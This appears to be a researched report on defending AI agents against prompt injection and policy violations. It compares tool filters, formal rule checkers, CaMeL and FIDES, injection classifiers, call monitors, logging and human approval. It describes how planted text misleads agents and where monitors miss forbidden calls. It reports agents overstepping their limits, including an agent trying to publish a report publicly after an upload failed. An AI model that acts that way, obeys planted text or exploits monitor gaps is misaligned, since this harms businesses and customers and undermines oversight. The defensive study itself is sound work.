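A defence called Tool Filter automates this. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model picks the tools that the task needs, and the host removes the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 20 times against one with the filter. The filter can't help when the attack uses a tool that the task also needs. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the payment tool has to stay, and planted text can supply a different account number.

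Narrower scopes limit what the remaining tools can reach. The US National Security Agency, in its May 2026 guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, criticises the blanket access that users grant to GitHub's MCP server when permission for particular repositories or operations would be enough. It recommends giving each server access only to the files and networks it needs, and keeping tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data. It also recommends checking the arguments of every call against a defined format, an expected range and the context in which the server will use them.

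The guidance also notes that MCP's core specification doesn't require tokens to expire. A token that can refund only one order and expires after ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that can refund any order for a year. But the narrower token gives no protection if planted text misleads the agent while the token is valid.

The NSA recommends these measures but reports no tests of how many attacks they would stop. Most are long-established security practice and cost little, so a business hardly needs a trial before adopting them. But they can't enforce the refund rule, because the agent needs the refund tool to do its job.

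### The refund rule as a check

Suppose a customer paid $80 for an order that arrived 12 days ago. The model sends the refund server an order number and an amount. The server takes the customer's identity from a verified token and looks up everything else in its own database. It pays only if all four conditions hold:

buyer(order) = customer

earlier refunds(order) = 0

amount ≤ $100, and no more than the customer paid

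days since delivery ≤ 30

| Request | Right buyer? | First refund? | Amount allowed? | In time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer asks for $80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| The buyer asks for $80 again the next day | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| The buyer asks for a refund on someone else's order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| A buyer with an undamaged teapot says it arrived broken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |

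The two refusals don't depend on the model's judgment. A customer's claim that the first refund never arrived, or a note in the delivery record that a manager had waived the limit, could mislead the model, but the server would still find the earlier refund in its records. However, if the server accepted the customer's identity as an argument from the model, anyone who could mislead the model could also bypass the first condition.

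If two refund requests arrive together, a check for earlier refunds could find none for either, and both could succeed. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) solves this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. The reservation stays in place if the payment company's reply is lost, so the agent can't simply try again.

The check can't stop the case in the last row of the table, where the buyer is entitled to ask and the order qualifies, but the story is false. In a support ticket from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer claims that a staff member already agreed to a full refund. A false claim of that kind is easier to catch, because the shop can look it up in a list of approvals. The shop has no record of which teapots broke in the post, so it would have to ask for a photograph, require the customer to return the item, or accept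 some losses.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated retail business against customers who tell a plausible story and change tactics when the agent resists. Two existing defences lowered the failure rate by only 8 to 9 percentage points on average. One reason is that rules in code can allow a call when the fact that should block it appears only in the conversation. The failure rate is also a strict measure, because it includes agents that resist the customer but then don't complete a permitted alternative.

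### Testing rules for customer service

Sankar and colleagues ran the closest test of checks like the shop's. Their system, LeanGuard, holds each proposed call until code has compared it with the rules, the live database and a record of earlier events. The rules cover retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, and include conditions on who owns an order, whether the customer confirmed the action, and whether a one-time action has already happened. The team wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the checking code applies them exactly as written.

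Five small and medium-sized Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks with and without the guard. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, without the guard and none with it. Task completion fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when its refusals gave no explanation. When refusals named the broken rule and suggested what to do, completion was 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%.

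The explanation helps because many refused calls are easy to correct. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a retail case in which a customer returns a tablet bought with a gift card and wants the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on the account. A check that returns this reason lets the agent offer a permitted refund instead of giving up or repeating the call.

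No attackers took part in those 1,390 conversations. In a separate test with attackers, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents in that test could read data and not change it, so their completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On telecom tasks, completion stayed at about 75% because those tasks rarely require changes, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The two tests are encouraging, but neither shows LeanGuard stopping attackers while the agent issues legitimate refunds.

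### Progent: rules on tools and arguments

The shop can write its refund rule once, but a general office assistant needs different limits for each request. It needs to send email when the user asks it to write to Alice, but not when the user asks for a summary. To set these limits, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them.

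Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed recipient. Forbidding rules take priority, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows. In the team's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The rule-writing model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It allows a search for Alice's email and nothing else.
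2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read email and post on Slack.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. The new rules allow more, so they need approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient. This takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
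5. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for it and proposes a rule that allows this, the solver detects the extra permission and the approver can refuse.

If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a new set of rules P′ takes effect without approval only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The guarantee is that the agent's permissions can't grow unless someone approves. It assumes that the user is honest, that the attacker can't alter the agent itself, and that the approver makes good decisions. It doesn't cover harm done with permitted calls or through the agent's written answers.

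With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Those results come from a setting that automatically approved every request for more permissions, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. This makes the low rates more impressive, but the guarantee rules nothing out under automatic approval, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The rate was 2.5% when the rules were written at the start and never updated, and zero with a careful human reviewer. Only 6% of updates asked for more permissions, so the reviewer would have had few requests to check.

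Progent is also fairly easy to install, because it fits between an existing agent and its tools. It kept attack success around 1% with LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, in tests that ran AgentDojo's simulated tasks on MCP servers. The main overhead is the additional model calls that write and update the rules.

Progent alone is a poor fit for the refund rule for two reasons. First, it trusts the user, who in the shop's case is a customer. If a customer asks for a refund on a stranger's order, the model may write a rule that allows it, though a business can prevent this with fixed rules that take priority over the model's. Second, Progent's conditions apply to a call's arguments. The order number and amount don't show whether the shop has already refunded the order, so the refund server still has to check that.

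### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't change

Progent lets the agent read untrusted text but limits what it can do. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps such text away from the model that makes the plan. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes CaMeL's two models as a planner that never sees tool results and a quarantined model that reads them but makes no decisions.

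In the shop, the process might go like this:

1. The planner reads the customer's request and writes a short program. It fetches the order, finds out what the delivery note reports, refunds the order and mails a confirmation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs a fact from the delivery note, the quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
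4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the shop's policy, which might require the confirmation to go to an address from the customer's account.

Planted text can't add a step to the program, but it can supply a false value to an existing step, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with the two models separated, and still 23.1% with ordinary label tracking. The strictest tracking, which also follows indirect influence, stopped every attack, but it depends on complete policies, which are much harder to write for a real business than for a test.

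Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, retested several defences with attacks that adapt to whatever defence they meet. The figures here pool their results from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel workplaces:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attack success | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: tasks completed | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 34.7% | 89% | 16.5% |
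| Progent | 58% | 3.6% | 79% | 4.6% |
| CaMeL | 28% | Under 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |

CaMeL gave the best protection but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Out of only 57 tasks, Progent lost three with one model and six with the other, which could be chance, but CaMeL's losses are far too large for that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, describes CaMeL's losses on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program for data it can't see, and the models in the table are small and fast.

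The same difficulty means developers have to document the exact format of each tool's results in advance, or the program may look for a field that doesn't exist. CaMeL also replaces the agent's usual loop of calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call, so a business can't simply add it to an agent it already runs.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

In FIDES, a design from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the planner chooses one call at a time, as in the usual agent loop, but code attaches two labels to all the data it handles. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.

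Labels combine when data does. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both.

Simple tracking of untrusted data soon becomes useless, because after the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it does next counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planner. If an order lookup returns a delivery note, the planner receives a variable name instead of the text and can pass that name to another tool without reading the note.

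When the planner needs information from the text, it can query a quarantined model that has no tools and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. For example, the shop's planner could check whether the delivery note reports damage. A note containing false claims could produce a false "yes", but a one-word answer can't carry an instruction to send out the customer list.

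Before each call, the code applies two kinds of policy. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. The second allows information to go only to people who are permitted to read it. A policy can, for example, allow a message containing text from an untrusted web page only if the recipient is trusted.

With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues got these results on AgentDojo. The attack counts leave out cases that they judged harmless or wrongly scored:

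| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with its checks turned off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The FIDES paper emphasises that FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same checks. A business deciding whether to add any protection would instead compare FIDES with an unprotected agent. Averaged over the four workplaces, the unprotected agent completed 84% of its tasks and FIDES 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a better model than the one behind these figures, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer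 tasks. FIDES also takes more time and computing, because each question to the quarantined model adds a step.

The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation because the trust labels used in the test covered every place where an attack could appear. AgentDojo's data comes without such labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the test's attacks used it. A business has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted would let planted text reach the planner.

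The guarantee is also limited to direct flows of data, so it doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against poisoned ones unless the business checks them separately. Like CaMeL, it also trusts the user's messages, even when the user is a customer who is lying.

Later systems use labels in simpler ways. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that blocks outgoing email once untrusted text and sensitive data have both entered the agent's context, a combination similar to the one used in the GitHub and Supabase attacks. The tested attack failed in all five trials with this rule and succeeded in all five when the only defence was a prompt instruction not to leak data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted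 sources influenced a tool call's sensitive arguments.

### Who writes the rules

All of these guarantees depend on rules or labels that someone has to supply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this among Progent's limitations. If people write the rules by hand, they will make mistakes, and the code will enforce the wrong rules exactly as written.

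Sankar and colleagues had a model draft rules from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them before the experiment began. This produced 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines, which is a manageable amount for a business to review. The team acknowledges that the proofs don't help with writing the rules, because they can't detect a missing rule. Two of the rules were stricter than the policies and accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped.

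The main work in using FIDES is labeling data. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring some labels automatically, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A business could also relabel a document as trusted after a detector finds no planted instructions in it. They warn that this weakens the guarantee, because an attacker who can fool the detector can get a document with planted instructions labeled as trusted.

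Progent relies on a model to write rules during the task. That model reads the same untrusted results as the agent, so planted text might persuade it to loosen the limits. A solver detects any loosening, however convincing the text was. In the designers' tests, attacks aimed at the rule-writing model succeeded only marginally more often, even with every request to loosen the limits approved. The safeguard is sound if someone competent reviews these requests. A business that turns on automatic approval to save time loses the guarantee and relies on the model's judgment again.

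### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

Least privilege requires knowing what a task needs, and some requests don't specify it. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. A request to change the user's address to a stated one leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a given file leaves the amount and payee to the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list leaves the action itself to whoever wrote the list. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified everything and 87.5% when the user had left the action open.

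Open tasks are hard for any outside check because the legitimate instructions and the planted ones come from the same place. On AgentDyn, the newer test with more open-ended tasks, Progent's task completion collapsed:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attack success | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
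| None | 46.7% | 59.1% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 12.7% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.9% | 25.0% | 0.7% |

ROPE accepts a sensitive argument, such as a payee, only if its value can be traced to the user. In a test, agents using ROPE still completed most of the tasks they had completed without it, and ROPE stopped nearly all the attacks. Some of ROPE's designers helped run the test, so an independent retest would be useful. Still, the result suggests that checking where a value came from can prevent far fewer legitimate tasks from being completed than predicting which tools a task will need.

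Progent is designed to handle open tasks by letting permissions grow with approval. It updated its rules during these tests too, but that evidently didn't help enough. Costa and colleagues accept that FIDES will refuse some of these tasks. Several of AgentDojo's bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payments as intended. For less extreme cases, Costa and colleagues suggest a fixed list of permitted actions, so that an email could lead the agent to schedule a meeting or forward a message but not to do anything off the list.

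The shop has an easier task than the owner of a general assistant because it knows in advance that the job consists of reading an order, paying a refund and sending a confirmation, so it can write the conditions for each before any customer writes in. The requests it can't anticipate are mostly exceptions, such as one from a buyer who was in hospital when the 30 days ran out. The refund server will reject that request, and the agent can then only explain the rule or pass the case to staff.

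## What do monitoring and human approval catch?

A rule in code stops only the calls its author thought to forbid. Businesses therefore add monitors, programs or models that inspect tool descriptions, calls or results and flag or block some of them. They also ask people to approve some calls before the calls run.

A monitor can make two kinds of error, so judging one takes two numbers:

detection rate = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items

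false-alarm rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything detects every attack.

### Scanners that read tool descriptions

A description scanner reads the names, descriptions and argument schemas of a server's tools before an agent uses them. Simple scanners search for fixed phrases, and others use a language model to flag text that looks malicious.

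In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner from the network company Cisco in the mode that uses only set phrases. They ran it on the tool lists from 1,871 recorded agent sessions, many of which involved servers the researchers had tampered with. It flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the rest, so a flag was almost useless for identifying successful attacks. The 16.3% figure overstates the false alarms, because some of those sessions included a poisoned tool that the agent never used, but this doesn't affect the low detection rate.

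The scanner failed partly because it looked for phrases from published attacks, which the researchers had reworded. In addition, 52 of the 82 malicious modifications changed what a server did without changing its description, as the postmark-mcp package did. No scanner that reads only descriptions can catch those changes, and neither can pinning a tool's definition.

The researchers, several of whom work at Amazon, also present their own detectors, which examine a session after it ends. The three detectors they trained caught 92% to 98% of the same attacks, with false-alarm rates of 2.6% to 4.0%. But these were trained on other sessions from the same collection, an advantage that Cisco's scanner didn't have.

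A scanner that uses a language model should be harder to evade by rewording, but it can wrongly flag tools that have a legitimate need for powerful capabilities. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that the model in Cisco's scanner labelled such tools unsafe because it judged them by their descriptions, not their code. It would presumably flag a tool that pays out money too. Checking code can still produce false alarms. In a test on 100 servers described in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), Cisco's scanner compared each tool's code with its description and made two reports, both wrong. For *MalTool* (2026), two researchers examined 200 real tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

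Developers' own tests show better results. Alfred and Bob report that their daily scan caught all 20 poisoned tools they planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. With samples this small, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86% and the false-alarm rate as high as 7%. Alfred and Bob also chose the attacks themselves, and acknowledge that a plain-language instruction with no web address or obvious mention of a secret could get through.

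False alarms matter less here than in other kinds of monitoring, because a business connects a limited number of tools. If a scanner wrongly flags 16% of 40 tools, the business has six or seven descriptions to read. Missed attacks are the bigger problem, especially if the business trusts the scanner and doesn't read the descriptions it didn't flag.

### Classifiers that look for planted instructions

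An injection classifier checks each tool result before the agent reads it. If it finds something that looks like a planted instruction, the host can drop the result or stop the task. Most of these classifiers are small models that run quickly and work with any agent.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is the best independent comparison and covers 15 classifiers. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench to get results that were certain to be harmless, then planted published attacks in some of them. A third test, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. For the detection rates below, Liu set each classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. The last column uses each classifier's default setting.

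| Classifier | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

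PIGuard is the best classifier on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and most of the attacks that Liu used on τ-bench, but those attacks appeared only as short prompts, which didn't help PIGuard detect them inside tool results. Horizon-Labs was trained on similar-looking tool results but none of the attacks, and it scored highest on both agent tests. A business therefore can't rely on a published score unless the test data resembled its own tools' output.

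False alarms add up because one is enough to stop a task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results, including a message that confirmed a new password. An average task has three or four results, so these false alarms stopped 59.8% of the tasks. A classifier's false-alarm rate is easy to measure in advance. Its rate on one agent test predicted its rate on the other fairly well, and the shop could check the rate by running a classifier on a week of its own order lookups.

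The detection rates are upper limits, because the tests used a fixed set of attacks and real attackers adapt. A classifier that detects instructions may also miss a delivery note that falsely reports the teapot's return.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the host in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only adds a warning to a suspicious result before passing it on, so a false alarm doesn't stop the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with this defence and a call monitor in place. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without them, so the test is weak evidence of how much the monitors add. The result for OpenAI's Codex is more informative,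 because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

### Monitors that judge each call

A call monitor compares each proposed tool call with what the user asked for. Most published measurements come from coding agents, where a monitor can replace the person who would otherwise approve each command.

Claude Code's monitor, a language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving a bad call. It doesn't see tool results either, which keeps planted text away from it. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one flagged. Anthropic tested it on three sets of calls:

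| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from employees' work | Wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to business rules, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. Anthropic also describes an incident in its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the monitor blocked it.

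Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results from an independent test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which calls each product's monitor approved. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had the monitors judge the same calls again.

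| Product | Forbidden calls approved | Permitted calls blocked | Forbidden calls approved, limits stated | Permitted calls blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files linked to a range of tickets. The test's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't say so. Of the 143 forbidden calls, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so the high miss rates mostly reflect unstated rules. The requests were deliberately vague, but the problem is still realistic, as the airline's missing rule about other people's reservations showed.

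Some errors remained after the limits were stated. Hiding tool results from a monitor keeps out planted text, but the monitor then can't tell whose job is being cancelled if the command contains only the job's number. In a separate comparison with the rules stated, showing monitors the earlier results cut their misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Codex's monitor also sometimes identified a call as lacking permission but approved it anyway because the damage seemed small or reversible.

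In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave monitors the policy and the evidence from the start. They kept each action the same and changed only whether it was permitted. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegation was active and forbidden after someone revoked it. Two of the eight monitors judged all 160 cases correctly. At the other extreme, a monitor designed to detect harmful content approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because actions such as refunds contain nothing offensive.

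They also found that a block doesn't always mean the monitor reached a judgment. When they asked a small model for a detailed written review, the program couldn't read its decision in about three-quarters of cases and blocked the action each time. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code's monitor. Missed calls fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted calls, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

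Adding a second monitor can also block legitimate requests. In a test by Jing and colleagues, the best model wrongly approved one of 1,215 access requests. A second reviewer caught that error but rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first had approved.

### Limits on totals and sequences

A monitor that checks each call separately can let through forty $80 refunds to the same address in one afternoon, because each refund is acceptable on its own. Catching the pattern requires keeping a count across calls. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that adds up a customer's purchases over multiple calls to keep the agent within a budget.

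These controls predate agents. OWASP's *Business Logic Security Requirements* (2019) tells developers to process steps in order, limit particular actions and transactions, and control automated use. Its requirement that transactions take "realistic human time" doesn't suit agents, but the other requirements still apply.

A spending cap limits losses without having to detect abuse. If the shop usually refunds $2,000 a day, it could program the refund server to stop at $3,000 until a member of staff has looked. The shop could then lose at most $3,000 through refunds that day, whatever had misled the agent. The cap can still cause false alarms, because a badly packed shipment of teapots could also push refunds over the limit and delay honest customers' money. It also doesn't catch a thief who takes $80 a day.

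Alerts on unusual sequences need testing. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. One rule flagged any payment without an earlier approval. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so it flagged every payment. Together, the five rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the simulated bank, where most tasks involve moving money, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

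Kekatos and colleagues did better with a more specific rule, which flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records. Compared with flagging all payments, this cut false alarms in the bank from 11 to 6 of 25 runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. They also showed that planted text can evade a careless version of this check, so the list of known recipients has to come from lookups the agent actually made.

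The five general rules triggered an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports no false alarms in four case studies with 50 harmless conversations each. The rules cover specific duties, such as getting consent, and the test comes from the system's designers.

Generic alerts can be useless. When King and colleagues tried the default rules of Falco, a widely used program that watches for suspicious activity on servers, it flagged every session, harmful or not. Opening a command shell is unusual for a web server but routine for Claude Code.

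### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can have good error rates and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls and 10 are malicious. A monitor catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will catch 9 or 10 of the malicious calls and raise about 10,000 false alarms. In general, with N calls, M of them malicious, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

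share of alarms that are real = dM ÷ (dM + f(N − M))

Here, about 0.1% of alarms are correct. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend more than 330 hours finding those 9 or 10 calls, and they would probably stop paying attention long before the end.

The company could check only calls that can do serious damage, such as refunds, changes to bank details and emails to new addresses. Suppose there are 20,000 of these and they include 9 of the 10 malicious calls:

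| | All calls | High-risk calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious calls among them | 10 | 9 |
| Malicious calls caught, on average | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 200 |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 24 |

The company misses about one more malicious call, but the reviewers' workload is now manageable. This assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, which is optimistic. The results from AgentDojo's bank suggest that legitimate payments look more like fraudulent ones than order lookups do. At a 5% rate, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and only 1 alarm in about 118 would be real, though that is still much better than checking everything.

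How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on what happens next. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Thousands of false alarms are tolerable if the agent only has to retry after each one, but not if someone has to investigate them all.

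### What a log should record

A log doesn't stop anything, but it lets a business work out what happened and find similar cases. The Model Context Protocol specification says that clients should log tool use for audit purposes, without listing what to record. After a disputed refund, the shop would want at least these entries:

| Entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| User | Which customer the agent was serving |
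| Agent and model version | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Tool version and a hash of its definition | Whether the tool had changed since the shop approved it |
| Arguments and result | Which order the server refunded, and for how much |
| Source of the instruction | Whether the request came from the customer, a delivery note or a tool description |
| Approval | Who approved the call, and what they saw |

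The source is the hardest to record because a model's explanation of why it made a call isn't reliable. The host can at least record where each important value first appeared. If a bank account number first appeared in a delivery note, for example, an investigator has a good lead.

Kekatos and colleagues propose a similar list of twelve fields, including the time, the recipient, an approval number and the state of the data before and after the call. The list has no field for the tool's version, which a business would need to trace a case like postmark-mcp. They found no approvals in 6,899 AgentDojo runs and no timestamps in any of the three attack collections they examined. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contained the customer's explicit permission before a change. That permission appeared only as ordinary conversation, so a business that wants to check approvals automatically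 has to record them separately.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is the clearest published case of a log revealing an agent's mistake. Anthropic and the police site both had records of the tip, but it went unnoticed for weeks because nobody had read them with this problem in mind. With postmark-mcp, the agent's own log would have shown only successful emails. No public account clearly shows that missing logs delayed the discovery of an incident, but few victims publish enough detail to tell.

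Logs also supply test cases. Anthropic's 52 real examples came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A shop that keeps records of the refunds its staff reverse will gradually build its own test set.

### What MCP asks hosts to do

The Model Context Protocol specification says that applications should show which tools the model can use, indicate when it calls one, show the arguments before sending a call, and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. These are recommendations, so an application can omit them and still comply with the specification.

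To help a host decide when to ask, a tool's annotations can include four hints:

| Hint | What the server declares | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, and don't just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

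A host might run read-only tools without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. The defaults are cautious. In an early 2026 post, however, the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. At the time, no client displayed the hints in its approval prompts.

A hint can't prove that a tool is safe, because a malicious server can label a tool that deletes data as read-only. Even an accurate hint may not cover what the business cares about. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so the shop's developer could reasonably mark the refund tool as non-destructive. A host that asked for approval only before destructive calls would then allow every refund without approval. The hint about whether a call is safe to repeat would be more useful, because a host shouldn't repeat a refund.

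A server can also ask for confirmation itself, in the middle of a call. Körbächer's *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) mentions a tool that confirms before deleting. In earlier versions of MCP, the original call stayed open while the server waited for an answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this in the July revision. The server now ends its first reply with a list of what it still needs, and the client sends the call again with the answers. This suits a protocol without sessions, because no call has to stay open while someone decides.

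The shop's refund server could use this to pause any refund above $100 and ask for confirmation. But the question would go to whoever is using the agent, and in a customer-service chat that is the customer, who will confirm. For a real check, the shop has to send the question to an employee.

### Do people approve out of habit?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it had earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

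Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

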